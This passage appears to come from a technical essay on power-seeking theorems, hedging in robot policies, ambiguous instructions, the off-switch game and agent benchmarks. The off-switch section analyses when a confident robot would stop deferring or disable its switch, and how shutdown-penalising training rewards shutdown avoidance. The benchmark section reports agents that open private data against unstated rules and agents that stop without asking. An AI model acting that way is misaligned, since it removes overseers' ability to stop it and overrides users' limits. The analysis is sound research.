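The objection is weaker when we know which tasks developers used for training. Dividing room A into a hundred identical cupboards would change the count over shuffled rewards, but not the robot's orders. If the training tasks never reward a visit to Dreamland, a well-trained policy that is told its task has no reason to go there, however many states Dreamland contains.

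*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* already addresses part of this criticism. It acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that the theorem doesn't account for this, but says they may still find it hard to choose one that doesn't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't supply. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also states that its results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that they don't prove that future AI systems will seek power.

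Turner's doctoral thesis relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the results to a wide range of *retargetable* decision procedures, meaning those whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting such as the reward function. It also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake. This answers the objection that trained networks are rarely optimal, but we still need to know which settings developers will choose.

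The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion by counting complete plans. An agent that has randomly chosen desires, makes a plan and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. In the corridor example, it is as likely to prefer room A as room B. But two of the three plans begin with the corridor, so the agent is more likely to enter the corridor than room A. Gallow adds that power-seeking plans may leave more to chance, and that random desires create some bias against plans that do. In one disputed case, Gallow could not say which effect would be stronger.

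Tarsney defends part of the case for power-seeking against both Gallow and Thorstad. If one position makes strictly more lotteries available than another, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get there. Tarsney considers that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, which would make the prediction less certain. But if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than an attraction to power. This reply helps only if we know that little, and Tarsney does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals.

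Tarsney's proof that power cannot rank every position compares two positions with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Which position is better depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

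| Agent's values | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the first position to avoid its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please chooses the second to get the best chance of its one good outcome. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power based on first principles alone will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

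For a policy in training, the task distribution provides some of this missing information. Developers who know the probabilities and rewards can calculate the average value of every position, as in the last column of the corridor table, and rank the positions to find where a policy that isn't told its task should wait for an announcement. To predict what a policy that is told its task will do, they have to look at each task separately and count how often that task's best route passes through a given place.

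## Told policies that still act as if unsure

A policy that is told its task can treat each task as a separate problem only if its network uses the task identity and has enough capacity for a separate solution to each task. If either condition fails, the policy may act as if it had not been told, even when the order is on the screen. A policy may also have too little experience to know what a clear order requires in a new place.

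### One network for many tasks

Suppose a parcel belongs in one of ten equally likely rooms, and the robot can instead leave it on a hall table for a score of 0.8, whichever room is correct. A robot that is told the room averages 1 if its network can store all ten routes. If the network can store only two rules, the robot's best plan is to learn the route to one room and use the table for the other nine, which averages 0.82. If the network can store only one rule, the robot should always use the table, just as a robot that is never told the room should.

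A network can also use the identity, but too weakly. Suppose a robot must stop one meter left of center on task A and one meter right of center on task B, with a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the right spot. The label is −1 for A and 1 for B, and the network multiplies it by an adjustable weight k to get the stopping position. The penalty is then (1 − k)² on both tasks, so the best weight is 1. But developers often add a penalty for large weights to discourage memorization. If that penalty is λk², the best weight becomes

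k = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the robot stops halfway between the center and the right spot. As λ grows, it stops closer to the center, which is where a robot that isn't told its task should stop if the tasks are equally likely. If the network's weight starts near zero, the robot also stops close to the center early in training, then farther out as the network learns to use the label.

In both examples, the limitation leads to a compromise but gives the robot no reason to keep its options open, because a network that can't act on the task's identity at the start usually can't act on it later either.

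For a few dozen tasks, capacity seems to matter only in very small networks. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) looked for the smallest network that could perform the 40 standard tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. The network received camera images, the arm's position and a task number, with no written instruction. A network with 540,000 parameters succeeded in 95.1 percent of attempts. One 18 times larger reached 97.5 percent, while one with 240,000 parameters fell to 88.6 percent and one with 90,000 to 68.3 percent. The 240,000-parameter network still managed 95.2 percent on one group of short tasks but only 73.0 percent on long ones.

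Sendai and colleagues also checked whether the network used the task number. They gave a trained network with about a million parameters the number of a different task from the same group. Its success rate fell from 96.75 to 6.5 percent, so the task number largely determined what the robot did.

This network and the robot policies in the next two subsections learned mainly by copying demonstrations, not from reward, so they can show whether a network uses its task identity, but not whether training on reward would lead it to hedge.

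### Instructions that the scene makes redundant

The gap between the best told policy and the best untold policy is the most that training can gain by using the task's identity. If the camera image already reveals the task, that gap is zero. For example, a robot that sees a cabinet only when it is told to open it can ignore the instruction and still get a perfect score.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound. Write v for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action:

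I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how closely the action is tied to the instruction beyond what the scene explains. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, both sides are zero.

They tested the idea on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They trained one version normally and another without instructions, and compared the two versions' success rates on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

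| Group | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. In the Goal group, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, and a robot without instructions succeeds about a tenth of the time.

Models trained with instructions can often do without them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions only at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1 to 69.1 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 96.9 to 51.7 percent for π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. The older π0 depended on instructions much more, and its success fell from 94.2 to 18.5 percent. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar test in which OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object group with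 blank instructions as with the normal ones.

Lian and colleagues conclude that ordinary imitation can't teach a model to depend on a redundant instruction. The bound supports a narrower claim, since it applies only to combinations of scene and instruction like those in training. If the scene and instruction disagree, the training data don't determine which one the network will follow.

### When the scene and the instruction disagree

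Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but gave the robot new instructions that were possible in them. Under these instructions, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2 percent of attempts and the old one in 60.9 percent. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 percent and the old one in 78.6 percent. The presence of the old task's object seems to have contributed to these failures. When the researchers removed it from one set of scenes, average success on the new instructions across three models rose from 20 to 40 percent.

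A robot that carries out the old task behaves more like a policy that hasn't been told its task, expects no further information, and picks the task that usually goes with the scene. It isn't keeping its options open, and an observer could easily mistake it for a policy that is sure of its task.

Different networks can learn different rules from the same data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. When the angles differed most, π0 reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction in 99 percent of the swapped episodes. The much smaller SmolVLA never did, although it completed only 10 percent of the swapped tasks. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained image-and-language network made some versions follow the camera angle.

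The researchers then added a classifier to identify the task from the image features, and trained the visual part of the network to make this difficult. This made the image a less stable guide to the task, so the instruction became easier to learn from than the image. π0 stopped following the camera angle altogether, and its success on the swapped tasks rose from 0 to 48 percent. For π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs.

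A network can also respond to the words of an instruction without linking them to the objects they refer to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects away from their positions in training. π0.5 usually reached for the named object's old position. The instruction affected movement through two routes in the network. One passed through the image and helped the robot find the object, while the other went directly from the words to the movement. By a strict count, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in GR00T-N1.6, which scored 100 percent on instructions about position but 5 percent on instructions about color. The word "red"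 triggered the same movement regardless of where the red object was.

More varied training can overcome these shortcuts. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene. On four alternative tasks in those scenes, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two. *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer model from Physical Intelligence that was trained on a much broader mixture of data. In that data, robots clearing tables always put dishes in a bin for dishes and trash in the trash. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite direction, but only when given generated pictures of each intermediate goal.

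### Unsure because of limited training

Even a network that uses its instructions well may be given one it hasn't learned to interpret. Suppose the warehouse robot was trained on orders for bays 1 to 10 and now gets one for bay 14. The order is clear to the person who wrote it, but the robot's training is consistent with several locations for bay 14.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favors the map. But if it would misread more than 5 percent of unfamiliar maps, it should look through the windows in a new zoo.

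They model this situation as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the environment itself. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training environments, and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment given D. Each episode draws one environment from this distribution, and the agent acts in it without being told which one it is. A policy's expected return at test time is then

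J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π)

if the initial probabilities were right. This is the hidden-task objective again, with possible environments in place of tasks. It applies even if the agent can see the full state, because the agent may not know what that state implies.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that guesses the label of a clothing picture. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses a point and lets the agent guess again, up to 20 times. The agent can learn the right label for every training picture, so it never needs a second guess in training. On new pictures, an agent trained with DQN, a standard method, either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit.

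The best strategy is to guess the most likely label first and rule out each label that fails. If three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this strategy averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses, while repeating the first guess up to 20 times averages 0.4 × 20 = 8. An agent without memory can't rule anything out, so it should choose at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. With no time limit, it averages about 1.7 wrong guesses. In the experiment, an agent that ruled out failed labels did just as well as DQN on the training pictures and better on new ones, so training scores could not have revealed the difference.

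In this game, the agent learns by guessing, and no guess is hard to undo. Other cases call for caution. Ghosh and colleagues describe two equally likely environments. One action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. A third action always earns nothing. An agent without memory should always take the third action, even though it isn't the best choice in either environment. The agent takes it as a compromise between the two environments, not to wait for more information.

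They also developed a training method, LEEP, and tested it on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for departing from a combined policy. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher than PPO, a standard method, on the full range of levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse than its random starting policy, but LEEP avoided this decline. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from hedging.

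An agent in a new setting can therefore have good reason to hedge even after a clear instruction. The DQN agent, however, hedged too little, because its training had never rewarded a second guess.

### Would a habit of waiting persist?

Suppose the warehouse robot first trains with orders announced late and learns to wait in the hall. Its developers then show the order on the screen from the start. Waiting no longer helps the robot, but it may keep waiting in the hall.

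Turner has warned that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, without necessarily becoming the network's goal. The robot in the hall may have learned to calculate the value of its options, in which case a clear order would change the result. But it may have learned a simpler rule that earned the same reward, such as "stop between the doors until the announcement". That rule doesn't depend on uncertainty, so the robot may keep following it even after a clear order. A robot that keeps waiting therefore doesn't necessarily have the goal of keeping its options open.

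A policy that is told its task may still act as if unsure, because networks reuse computations that help on many tasks, and waiting was once useful on many of them. Training may also leave a computation in place when it does no harm. Zhang and colleagues found an example in π0.5, which has a direct route from words to movement. With this route blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, so the route was almost unnecessary there. But it misled the robot once the objects were moved.

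The case against persistence is that a told robot scores higher if it stops waiting. Let e be the probability that it goes straight to the right room for a reward of 1. Otherwise it waits for an announcement that is certain to come, and earns 0.9. Its expected reward is

J = e + 0.9(1 − e)

which is highest at e = 1. Further training on told episodes should therefore remove the habit, and it doesn't have to remove waiting in other episodes. If some orders still arrive late, the best policy waits only when the screen is blank.

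However, the correction can be slow. Suppose the network controls e through an adjustable number θ, with e = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), a standard way to turn any number into a probability. The slope that gradient ascent follows is then

dJ/dθ = 0.1 × e(1 − e)

The slope is 0.025 when the robot waits half the time, but only about 0.001 when it waits 99 percent of the time, because a robot that almost never enters at once rarely discovers that doing so is better. The slope also shrinks in proportion to the penalty for waiting, so the habit could last for a long time if the penalty is tiny. If the robot sees early orders only after training has ended, training can't correct the habit at all.

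Fang and colleagues ran one experiment close to this situation, training a version of π0.5 with the instructions randomly missing from some examples. Given new instructions in one set of familiar scenes, this version succeeded in 3.7 percent of attempts, compared with 24.4 percent for the ordinary version. It completed the old task instead in 86.5 percent of attempts, compared with 56.9 percent. Training without instructions seems to have taught the model to ignore them even when they were present. But the scenes in this training usually made the task clear, so the instructions added little information. π0.7 was also trained with parts of the prompt left out at random, and it still follows unusual instructions well.

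Researchers have tested whether networks use a task identity and whether shortcuts from training carry over to changed scenes. None of these experiments trained a policy to keep its options open while its task was hidden and then told it the task at the start, so it is still a conjecture that the habit would persist.

The two-room hall would make a simple test. Researchers could train one robot with late announcements and another with orders from the start, then give both early orders and turn the announcements off. If the first robot pauses and then enters the right room, it is using the order but still waits as it did in training. If it picks a room at random after the pause, it hasn't learned to use an early order. Further training on early orders would show how quickly either problem disappears.

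## Ambiguous instructions and three ways to respond

Someone who writes "clean up the old files" may want an assistant to delete them, move them to an archive or sort them into folders. The instruction only partly identifies the task, so the assistant is between a policy that is told its task and one that isn't. It can act on its best guess, or it can hedge by doing something that suits several readings, taking only steps that are easy to undo, or asking what the person meant.

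### An instruction as evidence

An instruction changes the probability of each task by Bayes' rule, like any other clue:

p(i | instruction) ∝ p(i) × P(instruction | i)

Here P(instruction | i) is the probability that someone who wanted task i would write that instruction. The table uses invented numbers for an office assistant, and the final probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

| What the person wants | Probability before | Chance of writing "clean up the old files" | Product | Probability after |
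|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Archive them | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Sort them | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Something else, such as a summary | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction rules out a summary and makes deletion the most likely task, but there is still a 40 percent chance that deleting the files would be a mistake. How much we can infer from the instruction depends on what else the person could have written. Many people who want files deleted would write "delete", so the vaguer phrase is weaker evidence for deletion. Context also helps. If a warning that the disk is full is four times as likely to come before a request for deletion as before either of the other requests, seeing one raises the probability of deletion from 0.6 to about 0.86.

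Told and untold policies are the two extremes of this model. If people would write a particular instruction only when they wanted one specific task, the assistant can identify the task from the instruction, which is the told case. If they would write it equally often whichever task they wanted, the assistant still has only the original task distribution to go on, which is the untold case.

Some ambiguities don't need clarifying because every reading calls for the same action. "Old" might mean more than one year old or more than two, but if no file in the folder is between those ages, the same files count as old either way.

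### When to guess, cover, stay reversible or ask

In the example with two rooms and a hall table, waiting paid when q(1 − max(p, h)) > c. The term in brackets was the average loss from the best action without further information. For an ambiguous instruction, q becomes the chance of a useful reply and c the cost of asking. Mistakes may also differ in how much they cost, so write L for the average loss from the best action the assistant could take without a reply. If a reply would let it avoid this loss entirely, asking pays when

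q × L > c

Losses here are measured in minutes of the user's time, and the probability that the user wanted the files deleted is still 0.6. If the assistant permanently deletes the files, the user loses no time if they wanted that. Otherwise they spend an hour rebuilding the files, so the average loss is 24 minutes.

The assistant could compromise by compressing the files into one, which frees most of the space and keeps the contents. Finishing the job then takes 5 minutes, whichever reading the user meant.

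A reversible choice is to move the files to a trash folder that empties after 30 days and leave a note. Someone who wanted the files deleted can empty the folder early, which takes 1 minute. Someone who didn't can restore them in 2 minutes if they see the note in time, but otherwise spends an hour rebuilding them.

Finally, the assistant could ask, which takes 3 minutes, and compress the files if no reply comes. The table gives the average loss in minutes, where q is the chance that the user responds to the question or the note in time.

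| Response | q = 0 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete (best guess) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Compress (cover the readings) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Move to trash (stay reversible) | 24.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Ask, then compress if no reply comes | 8 | 4 | 3.3 |

The instruction is equally ambiguous in every column, but the best response changes from compressing to asking to using the trash. If nobody will read the note, moving the files to the trash only delays their deletion. If the user will almost certainly read it, using the trash is better than asking, because restoring the files takes time only when the guess was wrong, while asking takes 3 minutes every time.

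The severity of a mistake matters as well. If the files were downloads that the user could replace in 3 minutes, deleting them would lose only 1.2 minutes on average. No other response does as well, so the assistant should act on its best guess. But an assistant that is 95 percent sure about deletion should still hesitate if a mistake would destroy ten hours of work, because the average loss would be 30 minutes, more than in the original example.

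As with the hall table, a good compromise reduces the value of asking. When the assistant can compress the files, L is 5 and asking is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. If its only options were to delete the files or ask, L would be 24 and asking would be worthwhile whenever q was above 0.125.

Training rewards questions only if something in the training environment answers them. If developers score finished work automatically and nobody replies, q is zero in every episode and a question can only lower the reward. Training then favors guessing or covering several readings, even on instructions that a real user would rather clarify.

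### An off switch as a person's option

A question lets a user choose between readings of an instruction, whereas an off switch only lets a person stop a robot or let it go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to leave that choice open.

The robot has a plan whose utility for the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats U as a random draw by Nature, similar to the draw of a reward function in the delayed specification game. In that game, the reward function was announced whatever the assistant did, but here the robot chooses whether to let the person decide. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to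 allow it or press the switch.

Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot defers, the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so it earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The gain of 0.4 is again the difference between E[max] and max E, but here the person holds the option and makes the later choice. The robot benefits because its objective is the person's utility.

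Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse for a robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The gain depends on how unsure the robot is that the plan is good. If U, the plan's value to the person, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, deferring gains about 0.40 when the mean is 0, but only 0.08 when the mean is 1.

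The robot also has to treat the person's use of the switch as evidence about U. If lightning turned the robot off half the time, regardless of whether its plan was good, waiting would earn only 0.1. A robot that thinks the person's decision is just as random has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the argument for maximizing the mean reward no longer holds when a person has an off switch, because the person can teach the robot something.

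### Objections to the off-switch game

People make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, the robot carries out a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then earns

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

This is more than the 0.2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks its plan is good with probability b, where b is at least one-half, acting earns 2b − 1 and deferring earns b − e. Deferring earns more when e < 1 − b, so the robot defers only to someone it considers less likely to be wrong than itself.

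| Robot's confidence (b) | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The last row leads to a serious objection. Once the robot knows U, it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something if the person ever errs. An agent that keeps learning what people want will therefore have less and less reason to let them stop it.

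Acting without deferring can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the rule uses the robot's own confidence. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure of its plans, but only 60 percent of them are good. It will act at once and earn 0.2 on average, whereas deferring to the person who errs 5 percent of the time would earn 0.55.

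One reply is that people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, the person errs 27 percent of the time when U is +1 or −1, but less than 1 percent when it is +5 or −5. This reply holds only if the person can recognize a large mistake, which the toddler could not.

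Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot may know exactly what a person values but lack a fact that the person has, so it might choose a plan the person knows would be disastrous. Like the robot looking for the nurse, it would be uncertain about the world rather than its task, and would still have a reason to defer. Perfect knowledge of someone's preferences would therefore not make b equal to 1, as long as the robot recognized that it might be missing a fact.

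In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate utilities from it. The paper proves that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. It therefore recommends that designers avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty. However, uncertainty is not sufficient, as the table shows for a robot that is 99 percent sure.

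The person may also take time to respond. If the robot acts anyway when no decision arrives, then with the original probabilities and a perfect judge, deferring is worthwhile when 0.4q > c. A robot that makes thousands of small decisions an hour therefore has little reason to submit each one to the person.

Finally, the game assumes that the robot's objective is the person's utility, but a trained policy learns from scores. If those scores count every shutdown as a failure and leave out the harm a bad plan would cause, training can reward the policy for avoiding shutdown, no matter how uncertain it is about what people want.

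### Whose options the agent protects

As in the sushi example, an agent can keep its own options open while limiting other people's. An assistant would do this if it moved the old files to storage that only it could open. Moving them to the trash folder keeps the user's options open too.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the agent's own options when two sources of information about a person's preferences conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system may become confident that she wants toast if it learns from her words, or equally confident that she wants cake if it learns from her choices.

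Combining the two systems' probabilities with Bayes' rule can give a worse result if either system misinterprets its evidence. Suppose each system gives 94.9 percent to its own top option, 5 percent to soup and 0.1 percent to the other's top option. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives soup a 57 percent chance, even though each system gave it only 5 percent.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to consider a broader set of possible reward functions. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as health and taste, and that either source may have some of the weights wrong. The set should therefore include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other, as well as intermediate trade-offs. It should also give similar probability to the behavior each source recommends, so that the agent preserves its ability to do either.

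If the set of candidates is too broad, though, the agent may be too cautious to do anything useful. They therefore want most of the candidates to agree wherever the two sources do. If both sources imply that a household robot should wash dishes with soap, the robot doesn't need to ask about soap. But if both sources share a mistake, the agent may fail to preserve its ability to correct it.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design looks for reward functions that fit behaviors between the two that the sources recommend. It assumes that each source leads to nearly optimal behavior for some real task in the training environment. In a simple test world, it balanced caution and usefulness well, and a variant was more likely to include the true reward. The researchers had to study learning and option preservation separately. Existing algorithms that combined acting with learning needed a lot of computation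 and worked only where preserving options wasn't a concern.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the agent instead protects the person's options without working out what the person wants. It tries to increase the person's *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the person's current action reveals about future states of the world. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons with equal probability. The choice gives one bit of information about what happens next if the buttons open different rooms, and none if they open the same room. Moving an obstacle out of someone's way can increase their empowerment, because more of their actions then lead to different outcomes.

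The measure is "effective" in that it depends on how the person actually behaves while working with the agent, not on the most they could achieve with some other policy. To estimate it, the agent only needs to know which actions are the person's. The method did better than earlier ones in simple simulated worlds, and the researchers also used it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

The paper also proves that when the agent looks far enough ahead, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person chooses actions somewhat randomly but favors better ones, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. It also assumes that the person could reach any state given unlimited time.

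These assumptions don't fit the example of the old files well. Most users care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to the rest. If the person could reach any state from any other, they could always restore a deleted file, and there would be no permanent mistakes to avoid. An agent that doesn't infer goals also ignores the evidence in the instruction. If 60 percent of the people who write "clean up the old files" want the files gone, an assistant that preserves every file doesn't do the job for most of those people.

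### OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents to the spec in September 2025. Under these principles, agents should stay within a scope agreed with the user and limit side effects, especially irreversible ones.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks the model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. When an agent is unsure of a user's goals, it should minimize the expected irreversible damage from a misunderstanding. In one of the document's examples, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption, because the user can easily correct it. In another, a model asked for the roster of "the Giants" should ask which team the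 user means or cover all the possibilities, unless its memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan.

In one example, similar to that of the old files, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In another example, a developer asks for a code translation and wants only valid code in return. The model should choose a reasonable version without asking where the code will run, because a program may be reading the output. If so, a question would get no reply and could break the program.

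OpenAI also suggests ways to reduce the burden of asking questions. The model should first look for the answer in the context, in files or on the web. If possible, it should start on preliminary work while it waits for a reply. Too many trivial requests for approval could train users to approve everything automatically, which would mean a higher error rate e in the off-switch game. So for a business trip to London, OpenAI recommends that the assistant send a single message covering the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and wait for approval before it books anything.

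The same document distinguishes between the user's options and the model's own. It forbids models from adopting self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources as goals in themselves, but it recommends backing up a user's files as a precaution before an irreversible step.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argued that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and act more independently. It also acknowledged that the company's models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

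OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where instructions leave something out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In the example of the old files, such context would change the probability of each reading. OpenAI also revised its guidance on side effects, according to the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

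Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already support the same answer. An unclear request is difficult when q × L is close to c, so that a slightly busier user or a slightly more valuable file would change the right response.

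## What language-model agents do with underspecified tasks

According to the theory, an assistant with an unclear instruction should ask more often when its best guess is less likely to be right, when a mistake would do more damage, and when a reply is likely and would take little effort. If it can't ask, it should prefer steps that are easy to undo. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to these predictions, although the researchers did not design them to test the theory. The experiments tested language-model agents that edit files, run commands and operate business software.

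### Missing goals and unstated rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 office and programming tasks. One version gives the agent everything it needs, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, for example, the full version tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent has to pick a suitable summary of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the agent is told only where the file is and which data are off limits.

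The researchers ran five models in four *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes instructions to a model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. They tried every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and followed the task's original rules, including any that the instruction left out.

| Version | Finished | Kept to the rules | Success (both) | Asked a question |
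|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

A low success rate on underspecified tasks doesn't prove that an agent has poor judgment, because even the best possible policy would fail many of them without more information. For example, an agent that writes a sensible summary of a file fails if the hidden task was to count its lines.

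When the goal was missing, the agents left the task unfinished without breaking any rules in 80.0 percent of runs. In some of these runs, the agent kept its options open. In a task about permissions for a shared folder, for example, one agent listed its tools, read the policy and asked which permissions the user wanted before changing anything. But many agents simply stopped. Huang and colleagues examined one model in one harness and found 112 runs that were unfinished but broke no rules, of which 55 contained a question and 57 did not.

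No user replied to any of the questions, so an agent that asked and waited did not finish its task. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average for the same model and harness on the fully specified task. Estimated success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals and from 25.0 to 31.6 percent for ambiguous goals, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for missing constraints. These estimates are generous because they assume that a reply supplies everything the agent lacks, and they ignore any rules the agent broke before asking. If the agent had asked a question in every run, the same method would give every version the fully specified task's success rate of 76.5 percent, so most of the possible gain was in runs where the agent never asked.

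The zero for missing constraints needs a caveat. In one task, the agent must find times for a customer meeting. The full instruction forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool that opens them carries a warning that the data are private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints removes both and encourages the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens a profile is doing what the instruction suggests and has little reason to suspect a restriction, so it has little uncertainty to hedge against.

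Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. In this version of the meeting task, the instruction forbids using clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the same profile as relevant to the final submission. An attentive agent could see that the limits were unclear, and it can't undo accessing private data. Yet across the 48 tasks, agents broke the rules in 53.4 percent of these runs and asked a question in 5.8 percent.

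By contrast, when unclear context left agents with several plausible data sources, they used about 69 percent more tokens than with full instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of this effort went into finding and comparing sources, which would be a form of gathering information. Only 27.8 percent of these runs succeeded, so the effort often failed to settle which source to use.

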